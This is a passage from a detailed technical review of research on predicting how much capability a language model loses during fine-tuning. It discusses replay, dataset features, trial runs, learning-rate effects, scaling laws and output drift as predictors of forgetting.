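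In most of their experiments, they replayed eight old examples after every 32 training steps. The chance of choosing an example was proportional to exp(predicted forgetting / 0.1), so an example with a predicted loss increase of 0.4 was about 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with a predicted increase of 0.1. To get the 30 measurements, they either completed a full practice run and then started again, or replayed random examples for the first 10% of training and then measured. The practice run doubles the compute needed for training, while measuring at 10% adds almost none but makes the predictions less accurate.

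Targeted replay worked slightly better than random replay. *Predicting Example Forgetting in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, a project page from the University of Southern California, reports that after fine-tuning, OLMo-7B's average loss on pretraining text was 2.3092 without replay, 2.2747 with random replay and 2.2730 with targeted replay. Better predictions wouldn't have helped much, since choosing examples by their true forgetting gave 2.2711. An earlier method by the same researchers had a much larger effect on FLAN-T5-3B, an older model, which lost 4.4% of its old answers without replay, 1.9% with random replay and 0.1% with targeted replay.

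The benefits of targeted replay also did not carry over to standard tests. When Jin and Ren fine-tuned OLMo-7B-Instruct on four new tasks, its average score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 39.9% to 21.0% without replay and 21.1% with targeted replay. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the score fell from 18.2% to 17.2% without replay and 17.4% with targeted replay. None of the improvements over random replay on these tests was statistically significant. A method can therefore predict increases in loss on old text without protecting the abilities a developer cares about.

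### Small models as stand-ins

Past runs of other models can also help with prediction. In *ProxyLM*, Anugraha, Winata and colleagues (2024) predicted the scores of large models after fine-tuning from the scores of much smaller models on the same data. They fitted a predictor to past results, using these scores along with features of the languages involved and of the dataset, such as its size and vocabulary. With the smallest model, prediction was up to 37 times faster than fine-tuning and testing the large model.

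The predictions were mostly of translation quality, measured in BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. For one model, M2M100, the prediction error on translation to and from English fell from 7.69 BLEU points with dataset and language features alone to 3.21 when results from four small stand-in models were added. The method predicted how well a model learns a new task, not what it forgets. It could also predict scores on a test of an old ability, provided that small models lose that ability under similar conditions.

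*ProxyLM* also shows how much a predictor's reported accuracy can depend on the choice of test cases. For translation among Indonesian regional languages, when Anugraha and colleagues split their records into training and test sets at random, the predictor without stand-ins had an error of only 1.11 points for a model called NLLB. When they instead held out all the records for one language at a time, the error rose to 8.28. With stand-ins, it rose from 1.56 to 3.79. In the random split, the training set included other results for every language in the test set, so the predictor could do well without learning anything that applied to a new language. The same could happen with alignment data if variants of one dataset end up in both the training and test sets.

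### Twenty-four features and a hundred steps

*TuneAhead* is the most developed version of this view. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA in more than 1,300 separate runs and tested each model on MMLU. They described each run with 24 numbers and fitted a predictor of the final score.

Fourteen of the numbers describe the dataset. They include its size, the lengths of its prompts and answers, the variety of its vocabulary, the share of near-duplicates, and the share of examples whose embeddings are far from the rest. They also include perplexity under the starting model and the KL divergence between the dataset's word frequencies and those of a pretraining corpus, so the method uses simple versions of both the likelihood view and the distance view.

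The other ten come from a 100-step trial run with the planned training settings. Some track where the training loss starts, how fast it falls and how much it fluctuates. Others measure the size of the gradients and whether successive gradients point the same way. The rest include how far the weights have moved, how much the loss rises when the weights are randomly disturbed, and how much the model's score has dropped on an unrelated task.

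Luo and colleagues combined the numbers using gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts runs by a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the near-duplicate share is above some value, and assigns each resulting group a number. The program fits the first tree to the past scores and each later tree to the errors that remain. The forecast is the sum of the numbers from up to 140 small trees. The error was 1.470 points with the trees and almost the same with support vector regression, at 1.472, but a simple neural network did much worse, at 4.17.

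| Predictor of the MMLU score | Typical error (points) | Forecasts within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the trial's loss curve in a straight line | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Perplexity | 6.58 | 32.8% |
| The 14 dataset features | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| The 10 trial features | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| How fast the loss falls in the trial | 3.33 | 67.5% |
| ProxyLM | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| All 24 features | 1.47 | 95.1% |

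The speed at which the loss falls predicted about as well by itself as all ten trial features together, so having many features is clearly not what matters most. The large improvement came from combining the trial features with the dataset features. A plausible reason is that the loss can fall quickly either because the data suits the model or because the data is repetitive, and the share of near-duplicates helps tell these cases apart.

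Extending the trial from 100 to 200 steps hardly helped. It raised the share of forecasts within 2 points only from 82.5% to 82.8%, while the average time rose from 7.8 to 12.1 minutes. But the datasets ranged from 500 to 25,000 examples and the batch size from 8 to 32, so 100 steps could cover anywhere from 3% of a dataset to about six passes through it. For the smallest datasets, the trial may have been most of the training, which would make the final score much easier to predict.

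### How damaged the runs were

Luo and colleagues made their datasets mainly from public instruction collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, along with imitations written by a language model. They varied the sample size and subject, and corrupted up to 20% of the labels. The datasets varied widely in quality, but some of the differences are much cruder than those between two serious candidates for alignment data.

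Most of these runs seem to have done severe damage. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 73.5% on MMLU before fine-tuning. Only 2.9% of the test runs in *TuneAhead* ended above 70%, and 56% ended below 50%. The prompt formats may differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of more than 20 points. One run that Luo and colleagues examined in detail scored 20.2%, which is worse than guessing, so the model may have stopped giving its answers in the expected form. After they lowered the learning rate, changed the optimizer's settings, and removed near-duplicates and outliers, the score rose to 48.7%. They present this large improvement as a success for the method's diagnosis, but the repaired model still scored about 25 points below the starting model.

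A pool like this makes a predictor look better than it is. Heavy damage leaves obvious signs, such as an erratic training loss, while a drop of two points may leave none. The wide range of scores also inflates the correlation. If the scores of a developer's real candidates had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 17, forecasts with the same error of 1.47 points would explain only 1 − (1.47/2)² = 46% of the variation, compared with 99% in the published test. The error might also be smaller among those candidates, but these results don't show whether it would be.

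Luo and colleagues divided the runs into training and test sets at random, which raises the same problem as the random splits in *ProxyLM*. They do not describe keeping variants of one source together, so a test run on 5,000 Alpaca examples might closely resemble some of the training runs, perhaps even using the same dataset with a different batch size. The published error of 1.47 points is evidence about new variants of familiar data, and the error for a new source of alignment data could be considerably larger.

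The training settings the result covers are also unclear. The experiment description lists learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00003, but the error breakdown by learning rate lists 0.0002 and 0.0003, about ten times higher. The higher rates would help explain why so many runs went badly.

### What the screening results imply

Luo and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to decide which runs to complete. The developer sets a minimum score and fully trains only the runs with forecasts above it. The published figures give the share of runs that truly pass the threshold, the share that the system selects, and the share of passing runs that it keeps. The share of selected runs that pass follows from these three:

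share of selected runs that pass = (share that truly pass × share of those kept) / share selected.

For a threshold of 70%, this is (2.9% × 84.0%) / 8.8%, or about 28%. The table below applies the same formula to every published threshold. The second column converts each threshold into a capability loss, assuming a starting score of 73.5%.

| Minimum score | Largest loss allowed (points) | Runs that truly pass | Runs selected | Passing runs kept | Selected runs that pass |
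|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.5 | 44.0% | 43.4% | 96.0% | 97% |
| 55% | 18.5 | 38.2% | 36.1% | 94.5% | about 100% |
| 60% | 13.5 | 30.3% | 27.6% | 91.3% | about 100% |
| 65% | 8.5 | 19.1% | 17.7% | 88.0% | 95% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 84.0% | 28% |

The system is excellent at avoiding severe capability loss. But Luo and colleagues use a 55% threshold in their main analysis, and if the starting model scored about 73.5%, a run could lose 18 points and still pass. Few developers would accept that loss. The 70% threshold matters most for alignment, and most of the selected runs fail it.

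That last row is based on few runs. In a test set of 370 runs, the system would select about 33, and about 9 of those would pass. Many of the rest may have finished just below 70%. The system is still useful at this threshold for narrowing down candidates. Following it would raise a developer's success rate from 2.9%, the rate for runs chosen at random, to 28%, while missing about one in six of the good runs.

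### New models, new tests and the cost of records

Luo and colleagues also applied the method to two other models, using new runs and fitting a new predictor for each. The error was 5.02 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 400 runs, and 3.75 points for Qwen2-0.5B, from 450. They attribute the higher errors to the smaller number of runs. The method still had lower errors than perplexity, which had errors of 10.01 and 9.37, but an error of 5 points is too large to tell a harmless dataset from one that causes a loss of several points. They caution that these results do not show that a predictor fitted to one model works on another.

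*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) addresses a related problem and gives some reason for optimism that a predictor fitted to past runs can work on new ones. It predicts which training passages a model will memorize, using labels from a single earlier run and measurements on the starting model, including how the loss on a passage responds to one gradient step. A predictor fitted to one subject, model family and model size also worked on others, in models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. However, memorization concerns the new data, while capability loss depends on how that data interacts with what the model had already learned. The experiments also did not include instruction tuning or RLHF.

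A developer who has to create the records from scratch would need 3,900 GPU-hours for 1,300 runs at three GPU-hours each, or 11,700 if each run is repeated with three random seeds, as in *TuneAhead*. Screening at the 55% threshold saves 58.4% of the training compute, or about 1.75 GPU-hours per candidate, so the developer would have to screen about 2,200 candidates to save even 3,900 GPU-hours. Screening is much more worthwhile for a large company that has already run thousands of fine-tuning experiments and kept the results.

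The predictor also forecasts scores only on the test used in its records, so the MMLU version covers only one kind of ability. Luo and colleagues tested the same models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and a predictor refitted to those scores had an error of 2.17 points. A developer who wanted forecasts for mathematics and programming would also need the past models' scores on tests of those skills. If the developer has kept the old models, testing them takes less compute than new training runs.

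### Measuring forgetting during the trial

One of the ten trial features measures capability loss directly. The system tests the starting model on an unrelated task, tests it again after the 100 steps, and subtracts the second score from the first. Luo and colleagues call early forgetting "surprisingly predictive" of later over-specialization, but they don't report how well this feature predicts on its own.

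This feature could make the method much more useful for alignment, because a developer could repeat the measurement for mathematics, programming and factual recall and see which was falling fastest. The method also depends less on understanding why forgetting happens than methods based on perplexity or gradients do, because it measures capability loss directly. Luo and colleagues estimate that the test adds one to two minutes.

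A trial of 100 steps may cause too little forgetting to measure. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and the trial changes 10 answers from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. The measured loss is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of questions alone. A developer could use more questions, or measure the change in the probability of each correct answer, which responds to smaller changes in the model. But the developer would still need past runs to estimate the final loss from the early one, since the loss might level off or accelerate.

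Different kinds of forgetting appear to happen at different speeds. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers pretrained transformers on sequences generated by a grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that no longer used some of its rules. The models quickly stopped producing the old patterns, but the internal representations behind those patterns deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. A short trial could therefore overstate capability loss, since a score might fall sharply when the model has only stopped using an ability it still has. It could also understate the loss if it ends before the slower damage to that ability begins.

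## The view that the model and training settings matter more than the data

Sceptics of forecasting argue that the same dataset often causes a severe capability loss in one training run and almost none in another. No score computed from the data alone can predict both results, so they argue that developers would do better to search for good training settings than to measure their data.

### One dataset, two very different losses

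The most direct evidence comes from *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* by Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026). They used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three new tasks: answering chemistry questions (Science), choosing the right calls to software tools (ToolUse), and answering questions from the US bar exam (MBE). Before and after training, they tested nine prior abilities: coding, following instructions, avoiding common falsehoods, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), and refusing harmful requests. For each task they tried all 21 combinations of seven learning rates, from 0.000005 to 0.0001, and three batch sizes, 16, 32 and 64, each with two passes through the data and three random seeds.

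For ToolUse, they also compared two settings using an earlier study's test procedure, which covers six of the nine abilities. The table shows the average over those six abilities and the results of three individual tests.

| Setting | ToolUse | Six prior abilities | Following instructions | Coding | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 | 64.02 | 71.76 |
| Rate 0.00001, batch 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 | 61.18 | 71.57 |
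| Rate 0.00005, batch 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 | 47.36 | 70.48 |

The gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on ToolUse, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and kept 9.27 points more on the prior abilities. The capability loss was 1.4 points with the gentler setting and 10.7 with the other. The best single forecast for this dataset would be 6.1, which would be wrong by 4.6 points in both cases.

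The gap was larger when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 128, the model gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 on other abilities. With a rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, it gained 12.1 points and lost nothing, so the less aggressive setting was better on both measures.

Most of the damage was to tasks where the model has to write out an answer. At the highest learning rate, scores on those tasks fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. In the ToolUse table, the aggressive run lost 33 points on following instructions and 1.3 on MMLU. A predictor fitted only to these MMLU scores would have missed nearly all of the loss.

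### Searching for settings instead of forecasting

Developers often keep whichever run scores best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues propose two other rules. One picks the run with the highest value of

utility = gain on the new task − average capability loss.

The other method is to cap the capability loss, for example at 2 points, and choose the run with the largest gain within that cap. On Science, choosing by the new-task score alone gave a gain of 36.8 points and a loss of 8.5, while choosing by utility gave a gain of 34.6 and a loss of 1.4.

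A weakness of the utility rule is that it averages over nine abilities, so a 9-point loss in one of them counts the same as a single point on the new task. For example, the MBE run it selected had lost 19 points on mathematics.

Trying all 21 combinations for every dataset takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tested a shortcut. The developer starts with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate, moves to lower rates if the capability loss exceeds 2 points and to higher ones otherwise, and finally checks a larger batch. This took four runs per task. It found the same settings as the full search on Science and ToolUse, but on MBE the settings it found were 2.7 points worse in utility. Testing just three abilities (MMLU, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) also led to the same choices as testing all nine.

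This is a serious alternative to forecasting when the developer has only one dataset and will train on it anyway. It is less attractive for choosing among fifty candidate datasets, which would take 200 runs.

In the same experiments, Joshi and colleagues looked for early warning signs of catastrophic forgetting in how far the weights moved and how the loss on the new task changed. They saw no noticeable difference between the runs with catastrophic forgetting and those without. This raises doubts about forecasts based on trial runs, since *TuneAhead* relies partly on such measurements. However, the *TuneAhead* runs varied much more in data quality, and repetitive or mislabeled data may affect the training loss more visibly than a high learning rate does.

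### Whether the model has to write its own training data

Several researchers had attributed forgetting to the source of the training answers. In ordinary SFT, people or other models write the answers. In on-policy training, the answers are sampled from the model being trained, and *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* both credited this with preserving old abilities. If they were right, a forecaster could learn a lot about capability loss just from knowing who wrote the answers.

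Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with an on-policy method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In SDFT, the model writes its own answer to a question. A slowly updated copy of the model, with the correct demonstration in its prompt, then computes next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's.

With settings chosen by utility, SFT and SDFT did about equally well on two tasks. On Science, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On ToolUse, both gained 28.5, while SFT lost 2.8 and SDFT lost 2.1. SDFT was clearly better on MBE, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, but both methods caused severe forgetting when the rate was high enough.

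They conclude that on-policy training is not what makes learning without forgetting possible. The results support this, since ordinary SFT sometimes achieved it too, but they don't show that the source of the answers is irrelevant. When Llama-3.2-1B learned MMLU questions, GRPO, an on-policy reinforcement learning method, gained 8.7 points and lost 0.1, while the better of the two SFT settings gained 6.2 and lost 2.7.

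### How far a lower learning rate helps

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, had already found a similar pattern in smaller models. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations with worked solutions, and measured general capability by averaging scores on instruction following, grade-school mathematics and coding. Raising the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.000005 increased the average MedCalc score from 53.4% to 55.8% but reduced the general score from 69.2% to 38.1%.

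No single learning rate is safe everywhere. The rate that did so much damage here was the lowest that Joshi and colleagues tried, and their gentle ToolUse setting used twice that rate. The models, datasets and numbers of steps all differ, and any of these could change how high the rate can go before forgetting becomes severe. A LoRA model may also learn very little at a rate that suits full training, since LoRA reached only 18.1% on MedCalc at 0.000001.

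Lowering the learning rate can even make capability loss worse. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compares two rates on Qwen3-14B-Base, which has had no instruction tuning, after one pass through reasoning data. The instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 0.00005, but to 40.5% at 0.00001. On MMLU-Pro, the higher rate raised the score from 61.8% to 69.3%, while the lower one reduced it to 58.6%. The lower-rate run may have stopped partway through learning a new way of answering. A second pass raised its MMLU-Pro score to 69.4%, which fits that explanation, but instruction following barely recovered.

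Lin and colleagues offer a theory of why small steps usually help. Suppose training has to improve the model's fit to the new data by a fixed amount Δ, measured as a fall in loss. Under their assumptions, the rise in loss on old text is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where λ is the size of each step in the model's output distribution, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. With k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.4 and Δ = 1, the limit is 0.30 at λ = 0.5 and 0.14 at λ = 0.1. As λ shrinks to zero, the limit falls only to 0.1. So even in a theory meant to explain the learning-rate effect, part of the limit depends on the data and can't be removed by taking smaller steps.

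### Scaling laws for forgetting

An older result seems to contradict the idea that good settings can largely separate learning from forgetting. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA on either OpenOrca, a set of general instructions, or 100 recent news articles. The measure of forgetting was how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's choice of next token on Wikipedia text. Within each dataset, forgetting followed a straight line:

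forgetting = s − c × (loss on the new data).

The line explained 94.5% of the variation for OpenOrca and 97.4% for the news articles. Kalajdzievski concluded that a developer who wants a given level of performance on the new data can't avoid the corresponding forgetting by stopping early or training fewer weights.

The two findings are compatible because Kalajdzievski's runs differed in the number of steps and the size of the LoRA matrices, while Joshi and colleagues changed the learning rate and batch size. The outcomes also differ, since Kalajdzievski's line relates two losses and Joshi and colleagues measured test scores.

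Kalajdzievski also fitted forgetting as a function of the number of trained weights P and the number of steps N:

forgetting = S − C [ (a/P)^α + (b/N)^β ]^ρ.

This formula explained slightly more of the variation, 96.0% and 97.7%. P and N are both known before training, so the formula could forecast forgetting from settings alone. However, each dataset needed its own constants. In the straight-line version, c was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles, so lowering the loss on the new data by 0.1 came with 0.17 and 0.11 more forgetting, respectively. A developer with a new dataset would need to do some training runs on it to find the constants.

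*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* extends the approach to runs that mix some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Its forgetting laws had an average error of 0.49%, but a small percentage of the total loss can be a large share of the increase caused by fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning raises the loss on pretraining text from 3.00 to 3.05, an error of 0.49% of the final loss is 0.015, which is 30% of the increase.

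These laws also have separate constants for each dataset. Datasets far from the pretraining text, such as a collection of mathematics problems, caused more forgetting and benefited most from the added text. This pattern supports the distance view, at least for forgetting measured as loss on pretraining text. It also shows that forgetting can depend heavily on how much old text to mix in, a choice separate from the alignment data.

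### The same data in different models

The starting model can matter as much as the settings. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven instruction-tuned models of 4 to 80 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with the same settings. After SFT on a mixture of legal and general data, the Llama models lost 13.5% of their starting score for following instructions, and the Gemma models lost 2.9%. The Gemma models lost more on knowledge and skills, which include mathematics and coding (11.3%, compared with 4.3% for Llama). Qwen models were stable on knowledge and skills but lost some ability in other languages. Larger models did not consistently forget less.

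For three medium-sized models, they then replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of data from Tulu 3, a general instruction collection. On average, the general data caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning, but less on reworded test questions. It made models worse at refusing unsafe requests and better at keeping to a required output format. For the same ability, the general data could do less harm than the legal data in one model and more in another. A developer who ranked the two datasets by a single score would therefore be wrong for many combinations of model and ability.

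Some of the differences between model families may come from the method. Settings that suit a Qwen model could be too aggressive for a Gemma model, and Thede and colleagues varied the learning rate only for LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B. They also report losses as percentages of the starting score, so the same loss in points looks larger in a weaker model. Half of the legal mixture was general data, so the two datasets probably looked more alike than purely legal and purely general data would have.

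Models differ in spare capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. The researchers pretrained models of this size on different amounts of English text and then taught them Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like the pretraining data. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other.

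The same paper connects this to Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), who reported that longer pretraining can make language models harder to fine-tune. The number of pretraining tokens per parameter is therefore a possible predictor, and forecasters can often look it up. But it describes the model, so it can't help them choose between two datasets. Another limitation is that the capacity experiments used tiny models.

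Spare capacity doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its earlier abilities, but replay can help. In one experiment, researchers taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. During training, they penalized changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated from an empty prompt. This removed almost all of the forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on replay text from another model's pretraining data made forgetting worse than no replay at all. In their smaller models, replay also allowed high learning rates without the usual damage. The Verilog data was the same with and without the penalty, so any score computed from that data alone would also be the same, despite the difference in forgetting.

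### Forecasts for given settings

Defenders of data-based prediction can accept all of this and make a narrower claim. A developer usually has a starting model and standard training settings, and wants to know which of several datasets will do the least damage. A forecast of capability loss under those settings is useful even if the loss would be different under others. This works only if the datasets cause different amounts of loss when the settings are the same.

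Datasets can differ in how much they reduce a model's capabilities even when the training settings are the same. Kalajdzievski used the same settings for both datasets, and training on the news articles lowered scores on ARC, a test of science reasoning, much more than training on OpenOrca. OpenOrca reduced refusals more. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, compared with 24 after training on the news articles and 16 after OpenOrca. The wording of the answers can matter too. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares the effects of training Qwen3.5-4B on two versions of the same answers, one rewritten by GPT-4.1 and one rewritten by Qwen itself. The model kept more of its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, after training on Qwen's version. That version also taught the intended character trait less strongly, so the model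 may have kept more of its score partly because it learned less.

Weaker evidence suggests that a dataset's effects carry over between models. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports changes on parts of MMLU-Pro after SFT on LIMO, a small set of mathematics problems with long solutions. Scores fell most in engineering, physics and chemistry for both Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with engineering down about 12% and 10% respectively. This could be a property of LIMO, or scores in those subjects could fall easily under any training, and results from one dataset can't show which.

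The harder question is whether a ranking made for one set of settings holds for another. Suppose the capability loss in points is

loss = aη + bη²,

where η is the learning rate in units of 0.00001, and a and b depend on the dataset. The second term allows damage to grow faster than the learning rate, as curvature can make it do. Here are two invented cases, each with two datasets and two learning rates:

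| | Dataset | a | b | Loss at η = 1 | Loss at η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking survives | A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| | B | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 15.0 |
| Ranking reverses | A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| | C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13.5 |

B is worse than A at every learning rate because both of its numbers are larger. C does less harm than A at the low rate and nearly twice as much at the high one. In this model, a reversal requires one dataset to have the larger a and the other the larger b, and it happens at

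η = (a_A − a_C) / (b_C − b_A) = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.

A single score for each dataset can rank A and C correctly on only one side of that point. A forecaster would need two numbers per dataset, or a score that depends on the learning rate.

A ranking of datasets may not be enough even if it holds across training settings. If the developer will accept a loss of at most 3 points, A and B are both acceptable at the low rate and both unacceptable at the high one. Whether to train at all therefore depends on the settings, and the data only affects which dataset is safer.

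Published experiments show both patterns. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on human answers, masking the unlikely tokens was safer at both of their learning rates, though the gap shrank from about 35 percentage points at the higher rate to 3 at the lower one.

The results of Joshi and colleagues for Llama-3.2-1B include a reversal. They trained the model on MMLU questions or on IFEval instructions at the same two settings:

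| Training data | Loss at rate 0.00002, batch 16 | Loss at rate 0.0001, batch 128 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.72 | 24.00 |
| IFEval | 3.88 | 20.77 |

Training on IFEval did more damage than training on MMLU at the gentle setting and less at the aggressive one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each loss is an average over five abilities that excludes the one the model was learning. Four of the five are the same in both rows, but the fifth is IFEval in the first row and MMLU in the second. At the gentle setting, a 5.8-point difference between the losses on those two tests would be enough to produce the whole gap.

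A developer who tunes the settings separately for each dataset needs to know how much the model can learn from each one before it loses too much capability. With a limit of 2 points of capability loss, the best SFT runs of Joshi and colleagues gained 34.6 points on Science, 25.1 on ToolUse and only 7.3 on MBE. So even after the search over settings that sceptics recommend, the datasets differed greatly in how much the model could learn from them within the limit. The test questions also differ in difficulty, but the MBE gain rose to 23.3 points when the limit was removed, so the model could learn that task, but only by losing more than 2 points of capability.

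Lin and colleagues come closest to a forecast that combines data and settings. They show that, under their assumptions, the largest safe step is proportional to

ε / √s,

where ε is the acceptable rise in loss on old text and s is the average number of unlikely tokens per example. If one dataset has 25 unlikely tokens per example and another has 100, the second needs steps half as large. A developer can count unlikely tokens before training, but would need an earlier run to find the constant of proportionality.

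They tested this on ESCI, a set of shopping searches matched with products. A learning rate of 0.000005 was too high when the training answers included reasoning, but it worked about as well as 0.000001 when the answers were only labels. The formula predicts this difference, but the answers with reasoning were also longer, so the experiment can't show that the unlikely tokens in particular were responsible.

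Most of the other studies lack part of a full test. Joshi and colleagues varied the settings on several datasets but didn't compare the results with perplexity or any other score computed from the data. Thede and colleagues compared datasets at only one set of settings, as did Kalajdzievski. *TuneAhead* varied the data and settings together and predicted final scores well, but it reports errors pooled across all runs, so readers can't tell whether its ranking of datasets stays correct when the learning rate changes. To test this directly, researchers could score perhaps twenty alignment datasets before training, train the same model on each at several learning rates, and compare the rankings at each rate.

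## Whether the change that tracks forgetting can be known in advance

A forecast that holds across training settings needs a measurement that responds to both the data and the settings. Drift responds to both, because the same data moves a model's outputs further at a higher learning rate. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal made the best-known case for it in *RL's Razor*. They measured drift as

KL(starting model ‖ fine-tuned model),

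averaged over prompts from the new task, and argued that this one number largely determines how much a model forgets. Measuring it requires no tests of old abilities, which is convenient because nobody can list everything a language model knows how to do.

### Forgetting plotted against drift

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools, using either SFT or the reinforcement learning method GRPO. They made dozens of models with different training settings and scored them on six unrelated tests. Among models with similar scores on the new task, those trained with GRPO had lost much less performance on the unrelated tests. Part of that gap may come from the SFT settings, as Joshi and colleagues later argued, but the claim about drift doesn't depend on which method causes less forgetting.

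Training language models to convergence with reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also built a much smaller test. A three-layer network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to identify handwritten digits as odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all counted as correct. The researchers then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. They had about 500 results per method, including intermediate checkpoints. When forgetting was plotted against drift, SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve, as did SFT with two different sets of correct labels. A quadratic function of drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

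In the language models, R² was 0.71, not 0.96. That leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.71), or about 54% of the standard deviation of forgetting. If forgetting varied across runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, someone who knew the drift exactly would still typically miss by about 5.4 points. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of drift and accuracy, and note that the errors average zero. But the errors of an ordinary least-squares curve always average zero, so this doesn't show that noise is the cause.

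They also tried other measures of how much training had changed the network:

| Measure of change | R² in the image task |
|---|---|
| KL(starting model ‖ fine-tuned model) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned model ‖ starting model) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, largest stretching effect (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
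| Squared changes in output probability | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations (two versions) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

All of these figures come from the image task. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the same ordering in language models. In its reinforcement learning runs with two optimizers, drift tracked forgetting more closely than the learning rate or the size of the weight change did. The optimizer that caused less drift also preserved slightly more of the old abilities in all four comparisons, but the differences were only 0.02 to 0.65 points and generally within the variation between random seeds.

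None of the measures in the table can be computed until training has changed the model, so a developer who wants to use the curve to predict forgetting in advance has to predict the drift first.

Drift could still be useful as an alarm during training. Joshi and colleagues' unsuccessful alarms used weight change and loss on the new task, not drift in the outputs. But a direct test of old abilities may work better when one is available. In *STABLE*, Hoy and Celik (2025) made a series of small factual updates to Qwen2.5-7B and shrank or rejected any that exceeded a limit. They tried limits on drift, on lost confidence and on the number of old questions the model now got wrong. All three led to comparable drift, but the limit on wrong answers gave the best accuracy. The comparison is only suggestive, because they measured drift with the fine-tuned model first and reported the better of two evaluations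 for each limit.

### Labels that move the model least

If drift determines forgetting, SFT should forget very little when its labels require very little drift. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the image task by calculating, for each picture, the distribution of labels that is always correct and as close as possible to the starting network's own. (Their formula puts the starting network first in the KL divergence, which makes it infinite whenever that network gives a wrong label any probability. Ignoring the wrong labels fixes this, and gives the same solution as reversing the order.)

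Suppose that, given an image of a 4, the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to the label 4, 0.2 to the label 0, and 0.2 to the odd digits combined. The closest correct distribution drops the odd digits and rescales the rest, giving 4 a probability of 0.75 and 0 a probability of 0.25. Its KL divergence from the starting network is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. A dataset that labels every even digit 0 is just as correct, but its divergence is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats.

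SFT on the closest labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy. SFT on labels produced by a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for forecasting, because the researchers calculated the closest labels before training, using only the starting network and the rule for a correct answer.

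The calculation also gives a lower limit on drift for language models. If a model answers a question correctly with probability s, making it always correct requires a divergence from the starting model of at least −ln s, summed over the whole answer. This limit is 0.69 nats when s is 50% and 4.6 nats when s is 1%. A developer can estimate s by sampling answers before training. But the limit is the same for every dataset of correct answers, and a particular dataset may require much more drift.

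### What the data's likelihood says about drift

For a particular dataset, the starting model's loss gives a partial estimate. If training fitted the data exactly, the fine-tuned model's distribution would be the data's distribution, and

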